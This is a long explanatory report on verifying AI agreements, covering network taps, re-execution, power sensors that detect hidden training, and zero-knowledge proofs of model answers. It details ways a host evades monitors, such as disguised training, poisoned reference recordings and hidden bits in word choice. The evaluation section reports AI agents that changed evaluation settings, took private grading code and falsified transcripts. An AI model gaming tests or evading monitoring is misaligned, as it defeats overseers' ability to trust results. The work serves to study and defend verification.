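Suppose 3,000 checks a day produce one false alarm per thousand checks, or about 90 a month. A host that broke the rules in 0.1% of its requests would roughly double the number of alarms, and the verifier would notice. A host that broke them in 0.01% of requests would add about nine alarms a month, which would be hard to spot because the monthly total varies by about that much by chance. On a system that handles 17 billion requests a day, that host could make 1.7 million illicit ones.

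Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system first and learn which faults are common. They would also agree in advance on a procedure in which the host reveals more and more information until the cause is clear. He has not designed the procedure and asks what negotiators could learn from checks on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. New START had a commission for such disputes, but it dealt with at most 36 inspections a year between the two countries, not thousands of checks a day.

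An agreement based on approved models would be easier to verify than one based on banned uses, because software can reliably check whether a model is on an approved list. Deciding whether a conversation was part of a fraud takes judgment, and Cankaya would have AI models make that decision. Two commenters on LessWrong expected these AI inspectors to raise many false alarms, which a cheating host could use to teach the verifier to ignore alarms. One of them added that no dispute procedure could make up for this, because the error rate comes from the inspectors themselves. Cankaya lists as open problems the inspectors' error rates and the danger that someone will trick them with instructions hidden in the text they read.

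### Why the same request can get two answers

Re-execution would produce many false alarms if an honest host's computation gave a different result the second time. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps four digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,000.4 to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001.

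A language model does billions of such additions to score the possible next words. If "agree" and "accept" have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher. Every later word depends on that choice, so the rest of the answer may differ too. Chatbots also choose words partly at random, but a host can record the random numbers and reuse them.

The order of additions depends on the type of chip, the software version, how the host divides the model among its chips, and the batch size (the number of requests the chips process together). The same question can therefore get a different answer when the service is busy. Cankaya found that, under identical conditions, results varied only when parts of a chip added numbers to a shared total in whatever order they finished, which software can avoid.

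Cankaya's solution is to have the host record these conditions along with the exact model weights. Only the batch size, a single number, changes from moment to moment. A different machine can then add in the same order and get exactly the same result. Cankaya demonstrated this in 2026 with Qwen3 4B, a small open model, but his program is a proof of concept that he has not optimized for speed.

Other researchers have taken different approaches to the problem, as Cankaya describes:

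- *Verde* (2025) fixed the order of additions and used more precise numbers, and got identical results on several types of Nvidia chip.
- *DiFR* (2025) accepts small differences and tests whether they are too large to be rounding. It can detect that a host has stored the model in a less precise number format, which is a common way to save money.
- *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) used statistics on inexact re-execution to limit how much stolen data a host's servers could hide in their answers. The limit was orders of magnitude tighter than earlier ones.

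The third result matters because any unexplained difference could hide a message. If a model could plausibly have produced either "agree" or "accept", a rigged server could use the choice between them to send one bit, which exact re-execution would prevent.

A commenter on LessWrong objected that exact re-execution requires every part of the software to behave predictably, including code that the host gets from other companies and can't change, and that one update could break this. Cankaya replied that the most widely used programs for running language models already give identical results under fixed conditions, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made the software for its V4 model give the same results whatever the batch size. The commenter accepted this for answering requests but not for training.

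Training is harder to check because each step changes the model. A computer can repeat one answer with the finished model and perhaps a few megabytes of text, but to repeat one training step it needs the exact state of the unfinished model, which can take up ten terabytes or more for a model with a trillion parameters. DeepSeek and the American company Thinking Machines both use predictable training software, and Thinking Machines put the slowdown at 5%. But Cankaya would start with checks on models in use and rely on audits of finished models until checks on training are ready.

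### What exists so far

Network taps are ordinary commercial products. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to copy and timestamp traffic in Frankfurt, and about 100 American telecommunications and internet providers have probes for legal wiretaps. These customers trust their own equipment, but nobody has yet built a tap for two governments that distrust each other.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, contains the most detailed design for a network tap. It describes a "Secure Gateway Device" that would capture traffic and remove places to hide messages in outgoing data. The paper estimates how much storage the records would need, but the device exists only as a schematic. Cankaya says engineers still have to test the idea of having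 processors check each other without assuming that any of them is trustworthy, and decide how to raise an alarm securely when the processors disagree.

Researchers have built some of the other parts. A team at Rice University reprogrammed a network switch to remove hidden messages from the headers and timing of packets. Cankaya would want a simpler device with the same functions fixed in its circuits, but nobody has made one. Another team built a prototype of a small, simple processor that checks the results of a larger, untrusted one before releasing them. Its design took 3,543 lines of code, few enough for a formal proof that it works correctly.

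Amodo Design, an engineering company in Sheffield, has done much of the practical work. It has compared types of tap and is studying whether splitters, which divert some of the light from the receiver, work on the fastest cables inside data centers. If they do, verifiers could sample traffic between chips as well as traffic entering and leaving the building.

Amodo has also tested memory wiping, which would remove any secret work left on the servers. The verifier fills a machine's memory with random data, then asks the machine to return randomly chosen pieces of it within a time limit. A machine that had kept other data would not have room for all the random data. Cankaya estimates that wiping would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of chips, and hours for its drives. Amodo's first test on a rack appears to have taken about a day and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped.

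Amodo is building a pilot system in Sheffield to check what models in use are doing. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Amodo's head, Tom Milton (2026), proposes that the British government's AI Security Institute try to disguise training as ordinary use and see whether the pilot detects it. He compares such tests to the mock weapons inspections Britain held at its own sensitive sites in 1988 and 1990, and to a joint US-Soviet experiment in monitoring nuclear tests. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* proposes a site for testing which combinations of methods withstand attack, and at what cost.

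Milton estimates that about 15 engineers worldwide work full time in this field and that total spending on verification technology for international agreements has been less than £15 million. He thinks a £10 million project would put Britain in the lead, though he acknowledges that his company stands to benefit. Interest in the field is wider, however, and more than 100 researchers and engineers attended the May *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which covered re-execution among other methods.

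Nobody has published a reliable cost estimate for the whole system. Cankaya thinks governments and companies would accept a system that cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitored, and ideally less than 1%, but these are targets. His estimate for the taps assumes that the traffic entering and leaving a data center is at most a hundred times what customers' requests would produce, and he says the actual makeup of that traffic is still an open question.

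Cankaya wants hardware that installers could deploy within weeks or months, using existing supply chains, once the research and testing are done. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford's Martin School, concludes that governments could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. That would probably still be faster than waiting for new chips, which by the estimate Ansari cites would not be in enough data centers before mid-2032.

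### Work that never passes a tap

A host could put its secret work in a data center the verifier does not know about. One commenter told Cankaya that the system would need chip tracking that both sides trusted. Cankaya agreed that the problem was very important but treated it as outside his design, and thought the solutions were more political than technical. Compute accounting could help find missing chips, but only if the verifier knew how many the host had bought.

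Monitoring could also push work into unmonitored buildings. The commenter who questioned exact re-execution expected both honest and dishonest developers to move their most serious work elsewhere if they had to give up some of their usual software or accept slower chips. DeepSeek's and Thinking Machines' experience suggests that the slowdown could be small. But a developer might also not want a rival government's computer to process its customers' conversations, even in a well-guarded room.

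Training spread across several known data centers would cause a different problem, because the sites exchange enormous amounts of data over long cables that are hard to guard. Cankaya would treat each site separately, require the host to account for all its traffic, and sample the fibers between sites at random so the host could not predict which one the verifier would check. He hopes that future data centers will be large enough to make such training unnecessary. If developers keep spreading their training runs over many sites, as Scher and Thiergart warn they might, verifiers will need a tap that can handle those cables, and nobody has shown that such a tap works.

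## Electrical current sensors as a check on declared AI work

A chip draws more current when it works harder, and the pattern of rises and falls depends on what the chip is computing. A verifier can record that pattern with a sensor clamped around the chip's power cable. The verifier can own the sensor, and the readings never pass through software that the host could edit. Installers can add sensors to chips already in use. The sensor never handles model weights or customers' conversations, which the network-tap design has to bring into a guarded room.

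Still, the readings may reveal more than they appear to. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) lists earlier attacks that used physical signals to recover a model's weights or reconstruct users' text. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes one, BarraCUDA, which extracted weights from the electromagnetic emissions of Nvidia chips. *Kraken* (Horváth, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) begins to examine how much a large language model's weights leak at a distance.

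A host would therefore want to limit how finely the sensor measures, and the verifier might lose little accuracy as a result. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded current about ten million times a second. When they cut the rate 256-fold, their accuracy at identifying the work fell only from 97% to 95%. They did not test how much private information the slower recordings would still contain.

Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides should agree on one simple, published sensor design. The host would keep the sensors off the internet, scan them, and take a random sample apart. Precise measurements might require a sensor for every chip, or millions in total. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

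### Classifiers trained on forbidden work

A classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples, can sort new current recordings into categories such as training a model and answering requests. Training is recognizable because the chip updates the model's parameters after processing a batch of text, which it does not do when answering requests. The current dips during this update because the chip spends much of it moving data to and from memory.

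Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a sensor around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip at Amodo Design, the company building the monitoring pilot in Sheffield. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished between training, answering requests and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

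They then recorded training under four disguises. To imitate a host using a new disguise, they trained the classifier on three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99% of the recordings when tested on three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% on the hardest. Adding a rule that checked for the dip in current raised this to at least 98%. However, they designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would detect a new one. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69% on the models for which they measured the slowdown.

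In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took once-a-second readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier used these readings to identify training with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of chip. They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to catch them. In the last round, the disguises were designed using knowledge of how the classifier worked, and it caught 43% to 87% of the ones it had not been retrained on. When the disguised training ran on several chips at once, the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it.

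Rahman and Tajdari think the verifier has the advantage. Training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much computation as only processing it, and a host can't avoid the extra energy use without giving up the training. But the host's own software reads the chip's counters, and it could invent values or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their results hold only if the hardware prevents this. Gargiulo and Kulp's external sensor avoids the problem, though someone would have to guard it.

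False alarms would also be a problem in a large data center. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier misclassified about 3% of the recordings of permitted work as training. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 600 chips at any given time in a data center with 20,000 chips doing permitted work.

### A check that learns only from declared work

A classifier works best on disguises that someone has anticipated. Scher and Thiergart proposed a check that does not need examples of forbidden work. Inspectors would get temporary access to the host's code and make a reference recording of its chips doing their usual permitted work. After that, they would need to see the code again only if the readings stopped resembling the reference. To escape notice, hidden training would have to look like the host's declared work, which is harder than just not looking like training.

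In November 2026, Kimpson (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*) tested this idea on an H200 GPU at Amodo, using the same type of current sensor as Gargiulo and Kulp. He recorded 23.4 hours of current. The declared work was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. He also recorded ordinary training, non-AI work and training disguised in five ways.

The check worked in three steps.

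1. Kimpson cut the recordings into five-second windows and described each with 25 numbers, such as how the signal was spread across frequencies. None of them depended on the overall size of the current.
2. A program studied windows of declared work only. It split them at random, over and over, and gave a high score to any window that ended up alone after a few splits, because such a window is unusual.
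3. Kimpson scored separate recordings of declared work and set the threshold so that 5% of those windows scored above it. From then on, the check flagged every window above the threshold.

The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows of hidden training for each of the five previously unseen disguises.

Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor, which raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows were suspicious. On the test day, training alternated with declared work on the chip in episodes lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor caught all 188 episodes that he scored, though an alarm was already on when 47 of them began. For episodes that set off a new alarm, the median delay was 3.0 seconds.

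The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time. It raised no alarms during those 28 minutes, when the chip was generating answers, but with so little data, the true alarm rate while generating answers could be as high as six an hour. Even one alarm per 8.8 hours on each chip would mean about 54,000 a day in a data center with 20,000 chips.

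The experiment had other limits. Kimpson used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the largest models. A company that serves many models would have to declare and record far more kinds of work. None of the disguises changed in response to the check, and Kimpson did not test the one that had been hardest for the two classifiers. The margin was also narrow, since the hidden run that most resembled declared work never scored below 0.658 and the threshold was 0.629.

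An alarm means only that the chip is doing something unlike its declared work. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work. It also flagged a run that carried out the steps of training but discarded every update. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which inspectors investigate before drawing any conclusion.

### When the reference recording is wrong

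The most important result concerns the reference recording, which inspectors have to make on the host's own chips. This recording has two parts: examples that train the program and separate recordings that set the threshold. Kimpson altered each part to see how the check would fail.

| Reference recording | Alarms on declared work | Hidden training | Test with known training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | One in 8.8 hours | Caught all 188 episodes | Passes |
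| Idle time missing from both parts | Almost constant when the chip is idle | Flagged, but the monitor is useless | Unnecessary, because the alarms reveal the fault |
| Idle time missing from the examples only | None | Missed all 188 episodes | Fails, revealing the fault |
| Training mixed into the threshold recordings | No increase | Missed the hardest run | Passes, so the fault stays hidden |
| Training mixed into the examples | No increase | Missed some kinds | Depends on the kind of training used |

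An honest mistake can cause the failure in the second row. Suppose the host declares that its chips will generate answers and sometimes sit idle, but inspectors record the chips only while they generate answers. An idle chip then doesn't match the recording, and in Kimpson's test the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time. He calls this a loud failure, and inspectors could fix it by making a better recording.

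In the third row, the program again learned only from a chip generating answers, but this time the threshold recordings included idle time. The idle windows were unfamiliar, so they scored high and pushed the threshold up to 0.786. Hidden training scored lower than that, so the monitor missed all of it. Because the monitor also raised no alarms on declared work during the test day, it looked as though it was working perfectly.

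A dishonest host could cause a silent failure on purpose by running training while the inspectors made the recording. Kimpson found that adding 18 windows of training to the 340 threshold windows was enough. The check sets the threshold so that 5% of the windows score above it. With 358 windows, 5% is about 18, so the threshold rose into the range of the training scores. The monitor then missed every window of the hidden run that most resembled declared work. Declared work set off even fewer flags than before, so nothing seemed wrong.

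Including training among the examples had a different effect, because the program learned to treat training as normal. When ordinary training made up 7% of the examples, the monitor missed all of another ordinary training run. But it still caught every window of training with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a method that uses less compute and changes only a small number of parameters. The monitor caught at least part of the run that was hardest to hide until training made up 60% of the examples.

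### Testing the monitor with known training

Inspectors can check for silent failures by running some training themselves and seeing whether the monitor flags it. Kimpson's working monitor flagged all ordinary training. The monitor that had idle time only in its threshold recordings flagged 0.17%, so a single test would have revealed the failure.

The same test would not have exposed the host that slipped 18 windows of training into the threshold recordings. That monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training, which looks very different from declared work, but it missed the hidden run, which looked more like declared work. Similarly, a test with LoRA would have found nothing wrong if the host had slipped ordinary training into the examples. Kimpson concludes that the test training must resemble declared work as closely as the hidden training would. Inspectors therefore need some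 idea of what they are looking for, even though the check learns only from permitted work.

It would be better to keep training out of the reference from the start. Kimpson wants inspectors to witness the recording under conditions that prevent the host from training, but he did not test how to arrange this. Scher and Thiergart warned that inspectors might struggle to be sure that the code they saw was the code actually running. Re-execution could help confirm that the declared work ran, but not that nothing else ran beside it. The problem is similar to proving that a reference warhead is genuine.

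Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier record the reference on its own hardware, where the host could not tamper with it. But the recording would then have to match chips in another building, and Kimpson had trouble matching even a single chip across days. With a reference made from about four minutes of one day's data, his test flagged 29% of the windows in which the same chip was doing the same kind of work on other days. His main reference avoided this by combining several sessions.

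A classifier could screen the reference recordings for training, but existing classifiers are unreliable at this. Kimpson rebuilt two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers from their published data and applied them to his recordings. The one trained on examples of disguised training caught the hardest hidden run, but also labeled every window of prompt reading as training. The other, trained without such examples, made few mistakes on prompt reading but missed the hidden run entirely. A classifier that Kimpson trained on recordings from his own chip did nearly as well as the check based on declared work, so much of the difficulty seems to come from moving a classifier to a new setting.

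### One meter for a whole data center

A verifier could put one meter on the cable that supplies the building instead of a sensor on every chip. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute at high power and then exchange results at lower power, about once a second. They do this at the same time, so the building's total power rises and falls with them.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a program to find this rhythm and follow it as it speeds up or slows down. They borrowed the method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. In simulations, five minutes of readings, taken twice a second, were enough to detect at least 96% of training runs that the host had not tried to hide, with false alarms 1% of the time.

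They also tried eight kinds of disguise. The strongest hid the training in 73% of five-minute observations, but the program still caught 87% of the disguised runs within a day. In a small training experiment, training with this disguise took 93% more computation to reach the same result. That might deter a company that was short of chips, but a government that badly wanted a secret model could decide to accept the extra computation.

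No one has yet tried the method on a real data center. The researchers based their simulation of training on published measurements, but had to build their own model of how power varies when chips answer requests. Batteries that smooth a building's demand could erase the rhythm, so the verifier might have to put a meter between the batteries and the chips. Other machines with a similar cycle could cause false alarms. If an agreement allowed small training runs, the meter would detect those too, and the verifier could not easily tell from its readings how large they were.

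### How much computing a power reading can hide

Compute accounting depends on how much work the chips did as well as what kind. Every operation uses energy, so a power meter gives some indication of the total. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (October 2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculated how much undeclared work a host could hide behind an accurate power reading. They tested Nvidia's A100 chip and found that the energy per operation varied by a factor of about 25, depending mainly on the number format and also on the data.

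Suppose a host declares that it is using 42% of an A100's capacity of 312 trillion operations a second, or 131 trillion. Even if the verifier has confirmed the number format, each operation could use anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), so the declared work could draw anywhere from 144 to 287 watts. That 143-watt range, plus 41 watts of uncertainty about the chip's background power use, leaves 184 watts that the verifier can't account for. Hidden operations in a lower-energy format might use only 0.51 picojoules each, so 184 watts could power about 360 trillion of them a second. This is 1.16 times the chip's capacity in the declared format, which is possible because the A100 can do twice as many operations a second in the lower-energy format.

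This is a worst case, and a real host might not get every advantage at once. But the researchers also ran honest and cheating jobs that used the same total energy, and the cheating jobs hid work equal to as much as 41% of the chip's capacity. A verifier with more information could lower the limit.

| What the verifier knows or assumes, cumulatively | Most computing the host could hide, as a share of one chip's capacity |
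|---|---|
| Total energy and the number format of the declared work | 116% |
| Energy cost of the declared work, measured by re-execution | 34% |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as the AI computations the researchers measured | 7.1% |
| The chip stays warmed up throughout | 5.9% |

The drop to 34% requires the verifier to know the chip's clock speed, because the energy an operation uses depends on the voltage, which rises and falls with the clock speed. Without that information, re-execution would leave the limit at about 100%. The researchers say verifiers can't yet measure the clock speed in a way they could trust, though an antenna beside the rack might eventually make this possible. The drop to 7.1% comes from excluding hidden operations that use unrealistically little energy. The operations that used the least energy in the experiment multiplied zeros, which would not help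 anyone train a model.

The researchers studied individual chips and did not calculate a limit for a whole data center. If the same percentages applied to 20,000 H100s, a host could hide up to 3 × 10²⁴ operations a month at 5.9%, nearly a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. At the 41% the researchers achieved in practice, it could hide 2 × 10²⁵ a month, twice the threshold.

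## Evaluation results produced on the developer's computers

Power sensors and network taps help check what a developer's chips are doing, but claims about what a model can do, or how safely it behaves, rest mostly on test scores. A single score depends on several things that a developer may control.

| Part of the test | Who usually controls it | How a developer could improve the score |
|---|---|---|
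| Questions | The evaluator, unless the developer wrote the test | Train the model on the questions |
| Model version | The developer | Enter a different model from the one it sells |
| Surrounding software and settings | The evaluator or the developer | Pick the setup that suits the model best |
| Grader | Whoever runs the test | Accept weaker answers as correct |
| Choice of runs | Whoever publishes the score | Repeat the test and publish the best result |

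An evaluator's unpublished questions still pass through the developer's servers to reach the model. A developer that kept copies could train its next model on them.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that a model must play without knowing the rules or the goal. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on it. But the same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, as Faisal reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Both results come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test.

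The two setups differ in what the model can remember. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a model on the standard setup carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup also preserves the model's reasoning between moves, in a form outsiders can't read, and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

The choice of setup changes which company is ahead. On the standard setup, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 81.2%, 11 points above GPT-6.2 Astra. On ARC Prize's main list of results, which includes adapted runs, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% and Fable 5.2 scores 97.72%.

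OpenAI had objected to the standard setup in July, when its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. The setup discarded the model's reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of keeping the reasoning and condensing old text instead of cutting it off. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model. ARC Prize replied that leaving out each company's special settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Both positions are reasonable, because a customer who uses OpenAI's own software will probably get something closer to the result with OpenAI's settings, while someone comparing companies wants everything except the model to be equal.

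Readers are misled when a score is reported without the setup that produced it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September launch announcement for an earlier version of the model, highlighted a score of 99.9%. Many news reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the first score came from the adapted setup and the second from the standard one. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet had made the same comparison. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, so the improvement on the same setup was 55 percentage points, not 92.

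### Which model took the test

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and announced that one of them, Maverick, had scored 1,417 on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers without knowing which models wrote them. The score put Maverick in second place, but it came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation and had not released. Meta disclosed this in its announcement, though not prominently. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and LMArena changed its rules. When the released version of Maverick went on the site, it ranked 32nd.

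LMArena could make this comparison because Meta had published the released model's weights. If a company keeps its weights secret, an evaluator sees only the answers and has to trust the company about which model produced them. The company could also switch models after the test. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* that a high-scoring model may cost more to run, which gives a company a reason to serve customers a cheaper one.

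### When the model interferes

A developer's own AI agents can also interfere with a test. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of an incident on July 19, 2026, in which five of the company's agents built on other agents' work to run commands on its research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

OpenAI presumably wanted accurate results, but its own agents had gained access to two parts of the test that OpenAI was supposed to control. The right model was cheating, so proof that it had produced every answer would not have helped. An evaluator can reduce this risk by keeping the grader on a computer that neither the model nor the developer can reach. The grader would also need a record of the agent's actions that the agent could not alter, because METR found that agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in had falsified results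 in their own transcripts.

### Confidential evaluations

The winning systems in ARC Prize's 2026 competition are open source and can run offline, so anyone can repeat their tests. A company that wants to keep its weights secret can't allow this. An evaluator may also have secrets, such as questions about biological weapons that the company could prepare for if it saw them in advance.

OpenMined, which develops privacy software, is working on evaluations in which neither side has to hand over its secrets. Koen van der Veen presented the approach at the *AViD Workshop 2026*. With confidential computing, such an evaluation could run as follows.

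1. The developer and the evaluator inspect the program that will run the test and agree on what it may release, such as a single score.
2. A server starts the program in protected memory, and its chips sign an attestation that includes the program's hash.
3. Each side checks the attestation. The developer then sends its encrypted weights and the evaluator sends its encrypted questions.
4. The program hashes the weights, runs the model on the questions and grades the answers. It releases the score and the hash of the weights under one signature.

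The hash binds the score to a particular set of weights. If the developer's ordinary servers can attest to the weights they have loaded, a customer could later check that the hashes match.

The program works like the information barriers designed for warheads and, like them, makes unexpected results hard to explain. If a model that usually scores 80% gets 40%, the developer can't check whether the questions were faulty, and the evaluator can't check whether the model gave bad answers or just used the wrong format. The two sides could agree to release more detail, but each extra detail may reveal something about the model or the questions.

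The usual weaknesses of confidential computing apply too. Both sides have to trust the chipmaker, the developer may be able to attack the hardware if the server is in its own building, and the largest models are still usually impractical to run this way.

### Running some of the answers again

An evaluator could instead keep all the answers and later have a random sample of the questions rerun on the weights that the developer named. If the developer used a stronger model for 5% of the questions, and rerunning a question always reveals a substitution, then rerunning 60 questions has about a 95% chance of catching at least one.

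An honest rerun can give a slightly different answer because of rounding. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by recording a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate calculations. Unlike ordinary hashes, these fingerprints are similar when the calculations are similar, so a checker can tolerate small rounding differences and still detect a changed model.

Whoever reruns the answers needs the model's weights. These are easy to get for an open-weight model like Llama 4, but a company that keeps its weights secret would insist on doing the rerun in a guarded room or on a confidential computing server, both of which have difficulties.

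### Proofs over committed weights

With a zero-knowledge proof, the weights can stay with the developer and the evaluator can do the checking on its own computer. Let *W* be the model's weights, *x* the question, and *f*(*x*, *W*) the answer the model computes. Before the test, the developer publishes a commitment *h* to its weights. It then sends each answer *y* with a proof that it knows weights *W* for which

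*H*(*W*) = *h* and *f*(*x*, *W*) = *y*

where *H* is the hash function. The evaluator can check the proof with only *h*, *x* and *y*. If the developer switched to another model halfway through, its weights would not match *h*, and it could not feasibly produce a valid proof.

It may seem odd that an evaluator could check a computation without repeating it. A simpler example from mathematics shows why this is possible. Language models spend most of their time multiplying tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose somebody claims that

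*A* = (1 2; 3 4), *B* = (5 6; 7 8), *A* × *B* = *C* = (19 22; 43 50)

where a semicolon starts a new row. Instead of redoing the multiplication, a checker picks two random numbers, say 1 and 3, and multiplies *B* by them to get 23 and 31. Multiplying *A* by those gives 85 and 193. Multiplying *C* by 1 and 3 also gives 85 and 193, so the claim passes. If the last number in *C* had been 51, the results would have been 85 and 196, and the claim would have failed.

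For two matrices with 5,000 rows and columns each, the full multiplication takes 125 billion small multiplications, and the check takes 75 million. The check works only if the random numbers are chosen after the claim is made, since somebody who knew them in advance could construct a false *C* that passed. In many proof systems, the prover commits to its results, then derives the random numbers by hashing the commitments. The checker in this example can see the numbers in the matrices, but further cryptography can hide them.

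South and colleagues used proofs of this kind in 2024 to verify test scores. Their software converts a model into a form suitable for proofs, produces a proof for each answer, and bundles the proofs into a certificate of the overall score. For a small model that recognizes handwritten digits, the certificate for the whole test was under 100 megabytes.

They also considered what the certificate should reveal. If it includes every answer, a competitor could use the answers to train a copycat model, but outsiders could also look for problems the developer had not mentioned. For example, a face recognition system might be accurate overall but much less accurate on some groups of people, which a certificate with only the overall score would hide. Their method revealed the model's general design even when the certificate contained only the overall score.

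After the test, a customer or regulator can challenge the developer to prove that an answer came from the weights that were tested. South and colleagues suggested giving the answer immediately and producing the proof later, since waiting for the proof would slow down the service. Proving a random sample of answers takes much less computation than proving all of them.

Their method was far too slow for large models. A language model needed a separate proof for every token, and the researchers demonstrated the method only on small models. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reported that the best zero-knowledge methods were still thousands of times slower than running a language model normally. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reached 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a 2019 model, and 86 for Google's Gemma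 3.

### FlashProve

On November 2, 2026, Anthropic published a much faster system called FlashProve, which its researchers built with colleagues at MIT, the Swiss university EPFL and the cryptography company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that users can't currently check whether a response came from the model the developer claims or from one that a routing service or an attacker secretly substituted, which is the problem FlashProve addresses.

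The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, the model at the center of the LMArena dispute. Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token, and FlashProve has to prove only the calculations that use those 17 billion. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the main figures.

| Step | Cost |
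|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for every 16 million requests or so |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 megabytes for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking a proof | 17 to 21 seconds on an ordinary processor |

*Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve is fastest when it works on 24 requests at once, which takes nearly four minutes. With one request at a time, its speed is about 17 tokens a second.

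Proving an answer still takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as producing it. No company would do that for every request, but an evaluator may not need every request proved. One H100 could prove all the answers in a test of 1,000 short questions in about two and a half hours, if each question and answer together came to 1,000 tokens. In Cankaya's example, randomly checking a service with 17 billion requests a day required 3,000 checks. If each check covered 1,024 tokens, one H100 could produce the proofs in under eight hours.

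FlashProve can handle at most 1,024 tokens per request (Razzaq, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, 2026), or about two pages of text. Many important tests are much longer. An agent playing a puzzle game or attacking a computer system can use millions of tokens. ARC Prize's standard run of GPT-6 Astra cost $26,098. If proofs raised the price in proportion to the GPU time, they would add about $2 million.

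The verifier runs the checking software on its own computer, so it does not have to trust any of the developer's equipment, regardless of which chips the developer used or who made them. This method comes closer than any other in this area to removing the problem of host-provided equipment, at least for checking which weights produced an answer.

The software could still have errors. Anthropic's model Claude helped write it. The team used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove the protocol's main security properties. Two checking programs, a slow one in Lean and a faster one in ordinary code, agreed on every test proof. But Anthropic does not promise that the technical report, the Lean version and the working code describe exactly the same system, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

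The program that produces the proofs has no such formal backing. An error in that program should not make a sound checker accept a false answer, but it could leak information about the weights. In arms-control terms, FlashProve's authentication is better supported than its certification. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress".

### Proofs of training

A proof about an answer doesn't show how the developer made the model. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way to prove facts about training too. The design could support claims about how much computing a training run used or what material the developer filtered out of the training text. The second kind of claim would help people judge test scores, because a developer could offer evidence that it had removed the test questions.

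Before training starts, the developer commits to the model's design, its initial weights and the training data. During training, the developer's chips keep hashing selected intermediate results, and network taps owned by the auditor hash the traffic between servers. Without the taps, a developer could make up a consistent set of records for a training run that never happened.

The auditor then picks a training step at random. The developer loads the weights it saved for that step, runs the step again, and feeds the intermediate results into a proof program. The program checks that these results match the earlier hashes, then recomputes a random sample of the numbers instead of the whole step. The auditor learns whether the step was genuine without seeing the design or the data.

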